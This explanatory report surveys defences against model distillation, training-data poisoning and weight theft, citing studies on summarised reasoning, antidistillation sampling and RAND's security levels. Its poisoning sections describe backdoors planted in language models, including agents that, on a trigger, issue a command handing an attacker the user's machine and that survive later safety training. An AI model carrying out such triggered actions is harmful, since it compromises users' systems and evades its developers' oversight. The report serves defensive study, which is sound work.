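Removing logit bias would break the software of honest developers who use it to keep a model's output within a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggested milder alternatives, such as replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or not allowing logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. The attack costs about ten times as much when the two features can't be combined. It remains possible with logit bias alone, so hiding log-probabilities doesn't prevent it.

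*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have since restricted log-probabilities. Starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic has also stopped letting customers write the opening words of Claude's answer, a feature called prefill. Such restrictions suit written guidance well, because an auditor can check in minutes whether an API offers a feature.

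### Hiding and summarising the reasoning

Because distillers value written-out reasoning, many companies no longer show it in full. Jiang compared removing the reasoning with several other simple changes to a teacher's output, training a Qwen2.5 7B Instruct student on 10,000 answers from a Qwen3 14B teacher. The simulated attacker was deliberately naive, asking each question once and using whatever came back. The table shows five of Jiang's nine variants. Its last column gives the average fall in the teacher's own scores, a measure of the harm to honest customers.

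| Change to the teacher's answers | Student's mathematics | Student's programming | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
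| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, and only on mathematics scores. Programming scores barely fell in any case, perhaps because finished code already contains the steps of the solution. Most of the other differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, since the mathematics test had only 500 problems and the programming test 164.

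These results are weaker evidence against the defences than they look. Jiang chose a student that was already capable, and the ten experiments don't include its scores before distillation. If a student distilled from a defended model scores as well as one distilled from an undefended model, it may have learned just as much, or both may have had little to learn.

Jiang's results may also overstate how much removing the reasoning harms the teacher, whose accuracy in mathematics fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a finished response should leave its final answer just as correct, so the fall probably comes from the way Jiang implemented the removal. The student may then have done badly because it learned from damaged answers. A commercial model that reasons privately and then replies would not have this problem, although its customers could not check the working.

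Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return a summary of a model's reasoning, as a compromise between showing all of it and showing none. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether this protects the model from distillation by training a student model on material built from the summaries and final answers. After distillation, this student did worse than one trained on the full reasoning, but after reinforcement learning the gap on the harder problems essentially disappeared. Testing only after distillation would therefore have made the summaries look like a successful defence.

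The researchers found similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They had no full reasoning from Gemini Flash 3.6 for comparison, but they expect its summaries to offer no more protection. A control experiment confirmed that the information in the summaries caused the improvement. However, student models trained on the GPT-5 mini and Gemini summaries sometimes did slightly worse on easier problems, and a small gap reappeared in the first test after a second round of training.

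The researchers obtained the full reasoning of the two commercial models through a flaw in how providers handled hidden text, and they reported the flaw to the companies. This flaw is separate from the weakness of summaries and easier to fix. Summaries can still keep passwords and other sensitive details in the reasoning from leaking, and they make extra work for the attacker.

### Altering the answers

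The joint advisory of September 2026 suggested giving suspected distillers altered answers. The best-studied method is antidistillation sampling, introduced in *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025). It is designed to keep answers useful to readers while harming any student model trained on them.

The method changes how the teacher picks each token. The provider doesn't know what the attacker's student looks like, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It first calculates how the stand-in's weights would have to move to make it worse at a task such as mathematics. It then keeps two copies of the stand-in, one normal and one with its weights nudged in that harmful direction. For every new token, both copies compute their probabilities. A token that the damaged copy prefers is one that would push a student towards the same damage, so the provider makes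 the teacher a little more likely to choose it. The adjusted score of a token x is:

score(x) = log p(x) / τ + λ · Δ(x)

Here p(x) is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ is the sampling temperature, and Δ(x) is the difference between the two copies' log-probabilities, divided by the size of the nudge. The provider chooses λ. The teacher behaves normally when λ is zero, and higher values harm both the student and the teacher's answers. The method also takes extra computing time, because the small model has to run twice for every token.

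In tests by Savani and colleagues, the teacher could keep 70% accuracy while a student trained on its text performed worse than it had before distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. Libon and colleagues reported that the student lost about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher lost 20%. That is a good ratio for a defence, but few companies would knowingly sell a product that had lost a fifth of its accuracy.

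The ratio also depends on the attacker being passive. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models, 5,231 questions and a slightly more active attacker. Lightly cleaning the collected text, which needs no further queries, made it useful to the student again at all five tested settings in which the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. An attacker with twice as many queries as questions recovered nearly all the lost ability at the three mildest of these settings. If the API also offered prefill, an attacker with a large enough budget recovered nearly all of it at all five.

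Libon and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies how many queries the attacker makes, how many distinct questions they ask and which API features they can access. Guidance that recommends altering answers could easily adopt this as a reporting requirement.

Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning to the test. The table shows the average accuracy of two student models in mathematics as the defence gets stronger.

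| Text the student learned from | Qwen 0.5B after distillation | Qwen 0.5B after reinforcement learning | Llama 3B after distillation | Llama 3B after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.3% | – | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Altered, teacher 10% worse | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Altered, teacher 30% worse | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
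| Altered, teacher 86% worse | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

The Llama result is more informative than the Qwen result, which the paper emphasises. With Llama, the unaltered text improved the student by 3.6 points over reinforcement learning alone, while the altered text left it two or three points worse than no text at all. With Qwen, the two milder settings made no difference once the student had finished training, but the unaltered text had improved that student by only 0.3 points, so the defence had almost no benefit to remove.

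Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work, though they suspect the student did worse because its teacher was worse. Their attacker also used neither the cleaning nor the extra queries that Libon and colleagues tried. They think even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a provider to accept, and this loss is a better argument against the defence than the claim that reinforcement learning defeats it.

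Accuracy scores also understate the harm to readers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) documents reasoning that antidistillation sampling had filled with broken grammar, nonsense tokens and loops of repeated words. Another method, Defensive Output Generation, produced text that changed subject abruptly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports answers to English questions that switched languages partway through. The final answer may still be correct in such cases, but a customer who wants to follow the reasoning has lost most of what they paid for.

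Newer methods rewrite the reasoning after the model has produced it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that this weakened students of up to 32B parameters, even though human judges found that the rewritten text kept its information. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) claims to cut a student's accuracy by up to 61.3% without harming the teacher. Both results are far better than Jiang's results with ordinary paraphrasing. The second method chooses its rewrites by testing them on stand-in students, which may explain part of the difference. However, its experiments mostly cover students that learn by imitation alone, so a provider shouldn't rely on the 61.3% figure until the method has been tested on students that also use reinforcement learning.

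Refusing to answer questions in a narrow field is a cruder defence but may work better. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a rival tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking skills, and failed because Fable refuses many questions about cybersecurity. A provider can use this defence where it already has a safety reason to refuse, but it couldn't stop answering questions about mathematics or programming.

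### Watermarks

A watermark can help to prove distillation afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. The provider adds a statistical pattern to its model's text that is too subtle for a reader to notice. If a student model learns the pattern, the provider can later query the student and test for it. A well-designed watermark barely affects honest customers.

It is uncertain whether the pattern survives the student's training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that its watermark did, with a false alarm rate near zero. The researchers tried three ways of removing it, and each time it remained detectable while the student lost much of its accuracy. *RAPID* (2026), a study of image generators, warns, however, that ordinary watermarks may not survive retraining. Javaheri and colleagues point out that text watermarks often break when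 someone rephrases the text.

A reliable watermark would be valuable even if it did not prevent distillation, because an independent laboratory could test a published model for it, which is not possible with private server logs. The company would need to have committed to the details of the watermark in advance.

### Rate limits and account-level detection

Rate limits and account monitoring are the most widely recommended defences and the least tested. Jiang left them out, and Libon and colleagues discuss them without measuring their effect. The results from Libon and colleagues do suggest that rate limits would have to be very strict, because their experiments used at most four queries per question, or about 21,000 in all. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could send that many with about 21 queries from each.

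A limit that covered all of an attacker's accounts together would be much harder to get around, but the provider would first have to work out which accounts belong together. Carlini and colleagues note that this requires pooling all users' queries, which poses significant risks to their privacy. They also warn that attackers have often beaten earlier systems for detecting malicious queries. *RAPID* describes such monitoring as useful for investigating abuse but insufficient on its own.

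Javaheri and colleagues are more hopeful about examining groups of related queries. They believe current systems mostly recognise campaigns in hindsight, although Google says it caught one in real time.

Even an accurate detector will flag mostly honest accounts when distillers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's one million accounts are distilling, and its detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest accounts, so fewer than 9% of its flags are right.

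Altering only the answers of flagged accounts would still harm far fewer people than altering everyone's, since 99% of honest customers would notice nothing. But it might not achieve much, because the detector misses 50 distillers. If each collected about 1,150 answers, the average per account in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, together they would have 57,500 unaltered answers. That is more than five times as many as Jiang's student model trained on, though a frontier developer might need far more.

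For nine in ten flagged accounts to be distillers, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 9,500. A second check could help the provider reach that rate. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 900 distillers and 100 honest accounts would fail both. Real checks are rarely independent, since a company that runs large automated jobs is likely to fail both. A human reviewer who can look at payment records and contact the customer would probably help more than a second algorithm.

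A flag from a detector like this therefore justifies investigating an account but is weak grounds for secretly degrading its answers. The provider could first ask the customer to verify their identity or explain their usage, which takes an honest customer a few minutes and may stop a distiller who registered under a false name. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes a related arrangement, in which authorised users see the original reasoning and everyone else gets an edited version. If the provider announced this rule, customers who needed the full reasoning would know how to get it.

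## Experiments on data poisoning and the controls on training data

Data poisoning exploits the data a developer takes in, unlike distillation, which exploits the answers it sends out. Experiments since 2023 show that outsiders could get bad data into popular training sets cheaply, and that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor. Developers have good controls against changes made to data after they have recorded a clean copy, but much weaker controls against data that was already bad when they collected it, which is the harder problem with text from the public web.

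### Where someone could alter the data

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of requests and good answers. Developers then often train it on preferences, using pairs of answers with the better one marked. Some use the pairs to build a separate reward model that scores answers, and others train the model directly on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They may then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

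Pretraining data is the easiest for outsiders to influence, since anyone can publish a web page. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Graf and colleagues, who found that planted content can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines. Hu and colleagues regard the data for later stages as usually safe because developers curate it privately. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though there is less research on how feasible this is. An employee with access to storage could alter the data for any stage, even after the company has checked it.

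### Split-view and frontrunning attacks

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways an attacker could do so.

Split-view poisoning exploits how maintainers distribute large image datasets. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, such lists don't include the images, so each user must download them from the original websites. By then, some of the sites' owners will have let their domain names lapse. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain and put different images at the old addresses, so users no longer get what the maintainer saw.

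At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or of a similar dataset, COYO-700M, for $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, and on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought domains that hosted 0.1% of its images.

Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and served no images from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on it. This changed how the model classified a chosen image in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

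They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, but found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements.

Frontrunning poisoning works on sites where the attacker can't keep control of a page. Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which keep whatever a page contained when it was copied. Wikipedia published its snapshot schedule, and its software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. If an attacker edits the article shortly before then, the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it an hour later.

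"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia by making malicious edits just before the site's periodic snapshots, which are used as training data. The median for other languages was 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures. But an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents would have to poison far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia.

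A simple technical remedy for split-view poisoning is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of every image along with its address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code, so the user's software can discard any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets added hashes. Three datasets released after the paper did not include them.

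A strict hash check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded more than 60% of the surviving images, probably almost all of them harmless. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep most of them, but an attacker can design an image to fool such a hash.

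The site that produces the snapshot can defend against frontrunning by copying pages in random order, so that attackers can't predict when a page will be copied. Carlini and colleagues calculated that doing this over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of English Wikipedia articles from a malicious edit made at a random time. The site can also delay the snapshot's release and apply corrections from trusted editors first. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither method works well against subtle edits that a human reviewer would accept, or on pages that few people watch.

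A general web crawl has no trusted original to hash and no editor to revert changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could accept content only if it appears on many independent sites, but they leave the details to future work.

### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute investigated how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Larger models generally got more clean data, following the usual recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter.

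The attack used a simple backdoor that was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the input. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Clean text also hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it may do little to make the model unlearn the response.

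Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

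### Why a percentage is the wrong limit

These results undermine any rule that sets a safe limit on untrusted data as a percentage, because the same percentage can protect a small model but leave a large one exposed. Suppose guidance allowed developers to take 0.001% of their training tokens from unvetted sources. For the smallest model in the study, trained on 12 billion tokens, the limit would be 120,000 tokens, less than a third of the poison that Souly and colleagues used. For the largest, trained on 260 billion, it would be 2.6 million tokens, six times as much as they used.

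A count would be a better basis for a rule, but 250 can't be assumed to hold for every model and attack. The study covered two kinds of simple behaviour in pretraining, and its largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

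Percentages remain useful for a different kind of harm, a general decline in the model's quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on clean data with otherwise identical models trained on partly corrupted data. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned fraction of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the experiments. In a standard smooth model of learning, a would equal 2, so doubling the fraction would quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues instead found non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training length. A percentage limit that seems tolerable in a small test may therefore be too high for a full training run, even for this kind of harm.

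### Backdoors in agents

Hu and colleagues studied a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored agent would run a command that gave the attacker control of the user's machine.

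The researchers tried two kinds of trigger: a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, and an ordinary string that could occur naturally in the victim's requests. The table shows how often the more effective version of the attack succeeded at the end of training.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
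| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate for a single attempt is lower, and could be as low as 8% when the reported figure is 92.7%. Hu and colleagues argue that this generous measure is appropriate because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker only has to succeed once.

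The attack grew stronger with model size, but all three models trained on the same amount of data. Developers normally train larger models on more data, so the table doesn't show what would happen if the amount of poisoned data stayed fixed while both the model and the dataset grew.

The backdoor also took far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack. A share of 0.1% corresponded to about 500,000 documents. With the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts after training on 2,500 poisoned documents, but on only 0.8% after training on 50,000. Hu and colleagues attribute this reversal to chance, since they trained only one model at each level. The result shows that a small dose can leave some trace of a complex backdoor, but it does not establish a reliable minimum dose.

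Ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The agents also almost never issued the command without the trigger.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

No stage of clean training removed the backdoor from Hu and colleagues' largest model. The ordinary trigger's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

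*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result for a different backdoor, which DPO on clean data deactivated. The researchers planted the backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, so that a trigger phrase would make the model answer requests it should refuse. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time before DPO.

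The two groups used preferences from the same public dataset, which teaches models to avoid harmful answers. Their results may differ because the dataset directly discourages obeying harmful requests but probably contains little about which commands an agent should run during routine work. If so, clean training removes a backdoor mainly when the training happens to cover the bad behaviour, and a developer can't count on that without knowing what the attacker wanted.

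More pretraining on clean data can also help. In the language-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training without poison for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they drew no general rule from only three mixtures.

According to *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can persist through safety training, and nobody yet knows how to remove them effectively from deployed models. Even when training on clean data removes a backdoor, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly confirm that the backdoor is gone. The researchers in these experiments could check only because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

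### The joint guidance of May 2025

The main official text on securing training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary, and in its release notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only "encouraged" critical infrastructure operators and others to review it. The agencies wrote it primarily for organisations that use AI in their operations, but parts address companies that build large models.

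The agencies recommend ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and record where data came from, in a signed database that only allows additions.
2. Check data for changes during storage and transport, using checksums and cryptographic hashes.
3. Digitally sign the original data, and have whoever revises it sign the revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure that isolates sensitive operations.
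5. Classify data by sensitivity and control who has access to it.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Keep data on certified secure storage devices.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking personal details.
9. Erase storage drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Assess the risks to data continually.

Most of these controls are ordinary data security, and several do more to keep data secret than to prevent poisoning. For example, masking personal details and erasing old drives don't keep a malicious web page out of the training data. Encryption and access controls make stored data harder to tamper with, but they don't help if a document was already poisoned when it was stored.

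The agencies also give advice on particular attacks, much of it taken from Carlini and colleagues. They recommend hashes against split-view poisoning, and random or delayed snapshots against frontrunning. For crawls of the open web, they suggest relying on content that appears on many sites. An organisation that can't afford to check crawled data properly shouldn't use it, according to the full text published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025). The advice is clear for a hospital or a power company, but a developer of large language models could hardly follow it and stay in business.

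The table matches the main controls to five ways of poisoning a dataset.

| Control | Split-view | Frontrunning | Page malicious from the start | Dishonest supplier | Insider alters stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's hashes, checked at download | Stops it | No | No | No | No |
| Random or delayed snapshots | No | Reduces it | No | No | No |
| Signed, add-only records of stored data | No | No | No | No | Detects it |
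| Access controls | No | No | No | No | Reduces it |
| Vetting of sources | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Filtering | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A hash or signature can reveal changes made to a file after it was hashed or signed, but not poisoning that happened earlier. If an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot is taken, every user's copy of the snapshot will contain the attacker's text and still match the hash. A contractor's signature on a poisoned dataset will also be valid, though it may help an investigator find out who supplied the data.

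Vetting helps a developer avoid anonymous websites and careless suppliers, but it can miss poisoned data from reputable sources. Frontrunning works on Wikipedia, which most developers would consider a good source, and in a split-view attack, the domain may have belonged to a reputable owner when the maintainer listed it. The agencies also suggest asking suppliers to formally certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but a supplier could honestly certify this and still deliver a backdoor it hadn't noticed.

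The experiments cast doubt on two other recommendations. The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples when there are few of them. In fine-tuning tests that Souly and colleagues published five months later, even a hundredfold increase in clean data barely weakened the attack. The agencies also say that abrupt changes in a system's performance suggest an attack, while gradual ones suggest that the world has changed since the training data was collected. This distinction may help detect crude sabotage, but a good backdoor doesn't visibly change performance until the trigger appears.

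### How much poison the filters catch

The agencies recommend filtering out suspicious data before training, but they concede that filtering is a "best-effort endeavor" and that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for web-scale data. They would like developers to publish test results for their filters. The results researchers have published so far vary enormously.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes poison hidden in training data that is presented as improving a model's benchmark scores. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters on 19 poisoned datasets of images and captions.

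| Filter | Material | Poison caught | Clean data wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | Poisoned examples for MMLU, a knowledge test | 2.8% | At most 5% |
| High perplexity | Poison with a meaning as its trigger | 0% | At most 5% |
| Detect-CLIP-Backdoor-Samples | Images and captions | 7.4% on average | – |
| CLIPScore Filtering | Images and captions | 36.5% on average | – |
| VDC | Images and captions | 46.9% on average | 23.0% on average |
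| TraceGuard | Images and captions | At least 90.0% | Up to 16.2% |

The perplexity filter did worse than chance, since flagging 5% of the examples at random would catch about 5% of the poison. It removes text that is hard for a language model to predict, and this poison was easier to predict than the clean examples. A second filter, which looked for examples that the model still got wrong after some training, also ranked the poison as cleaner than the clean data. Removing the examples that the filters ranked as cleanest would have worked better in these tests, but a defender would have had to know that beforehand, and the next attacker's poison might be hard to predict.

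TraceGuard is much better, but a 90% detection rate may not be enough, because the number of poisoned documents that get through also depends on how many the attacker plants. To keep that number below 100, the dose that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a filter has to catch more than 60% of 250 planted documents, more than 90% of 1,000, and more than 99% of 10,000. An attacker who can generate text automatically may be able to plant more documents with little effort.

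Filters also remove clean data. TraceGuard's second-highest false alarm rate was 10.0%. At that rate, it would discard about 40 million harmless images from a dataset the size of LAION-400M.

Ordinary quality filters are no substitute for defenses aimed at poisoning and may make the problem worse. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested the quality classifier from DCLM-baseline, an open pretraining dataset, on text from Poison Fountain, a campaign that feeds corrupted material to AI companies' web crawlers. The classifier rated 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. A developer who relied on this classifier alone would therefore increase the proportion of poison in its data. The paper also tested several filters on poison from three earlier studies, and the share of poisoned text that survived was always within 6.4 percentage points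 of the share of matching clean text that survived.

Some poison may be impossible to find by inspecting the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) present an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They say that even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker inserted the poison can't filter it out. They recommend that developers also examine the model's internal workings and audit it after training.

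### Searching for triggers and retraining

An audit can look for the trigger itself. In *ToxScreen* (2026), researchers fed candidate tokens to models with planted backdoors and recorded which tokens produced bad behaviour. They could recover single-token triggers wherever the backdoor worked.

This search is practical because a model's vocabulary may contain only about 100,000 tokens. A three-token trigger would have a million billion possible combinations, far too many to try one by one. A hit doesn't prove that someone poisoned the data, because some strings make a model misbehave without any backdoor. The researchers needed a second measurement, which they call curvature, to tell these ordinary jailbreaks from planted triggers.

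Triggers based on meaning may be easier to find in one respect. When the researchers trained a backdoor on a limited set of phrases for one concept, it generalized to prominent American politicians. A tester could therefore find such a backdoor by trying a few examples from each of many topics, without guessing the exact phrases. Ordinary users would also be more likely to trigger it by accident.

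If a search finds a backdoor, the developer can use its provenance records to decide what data to leave out when it retrains the model. If the poison came from one supplier, the developer can exclude all of that supplier's data and return to a version of the model from before it was trained on that data. The records will be much less help if the poison came from thousands of unrelated web pages.

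Since no developer can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does after deployment. The developer can run it in a restricted environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger, because the agent still has to issue the malicious command to do any damage. They protect less against a coding assistant that quietly writes insecure software, which may cause harm months later on someone else's computer.

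## Threat analysis and incidents of model weight theft

Stealing weights is harder than distillation or data poisoning because it requires access to the developer's internal systems. Defences against it are also harder to test, because researchers can distil a small model or plant a backdoor in one, but they can't stage a realistic attack by a foreign intelligence service on an AI company. Guidance on protecting weights therefore relies mostly on expert judgement and experience protecting other secrets. Much of it builds on RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

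### How RAND analysed the threat

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at companies that develop the most advanced AI models, and four others used to. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. Many knew the developers' systems well, although some worked for companies that would have to pay for the measures RAND recommended.

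RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. The list includes distillation and model extraction but not data poisoning. RAND included a method if it found a real case of its use against a digital system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said they knew of cases that weren't public.

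RAND then defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. The published scores roughly summarize these opinions, excluding any that known cases contradicted.

The scores helped determine which security level each defence belonged to. For example, if a method scored 1 for amateurs but 3 for criminal gangs, the defences against it would first appear in the level meant to stop the gangs. Eight of the 38 attack methods were infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

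The experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed about states. They were especially divided on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. The scores are therefore least reliable for state attackers, which worry governments most.

### The five security levels

Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table simplifies RAND's definitions and lists some of the measures each level adds.

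| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic access controls, encryption, multifactor login, regular software updates | – |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, hardware security keys, outside penetration tests | – |
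| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | A few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outbound data, encryption during use | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks or purpose-built secure hardware, no unsupervised access for anyone | 8 |

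A layer counts as independent if it should still protect the weights after every other layer has failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND treats the failure of any layer as a failure of the whole system. The standard is demanding because a state may know of several software flaws that nobody else has discovered, and just one of them could be enough to defeat a company's defenses if it relies on a single good barrier.

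SL2 doesn't cover insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. A company could reach SL2 by thoroughly following ordinary industry practice, and one employee could still steal its weights.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that no developer could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. It estimated that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and put in place. Some of the experts thought SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND did not specify which models need which level, so a developer using the scale to plan its defences must first decide how harmful the theft of a particular model would be.

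### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had been sharing its LLaMA model with researchers on request when the weights appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks show the danger of extra copies but provide little evidence of how well a company could resist a break-in.

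In the best-known criminal case involving AI trade secrets, American prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that runs them. Such files could help a rival build the machines it needs to train a model, but they don't contain a trained model. The case is evidence that insiders can take valuable AI technology, but it shouldn't count as a theft of weights.

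For 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported no direct attacks on frontier models by the government-backed hackers it tracks. But Google could report only the attacks it detected, and a careful thief would try to avoid detection. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

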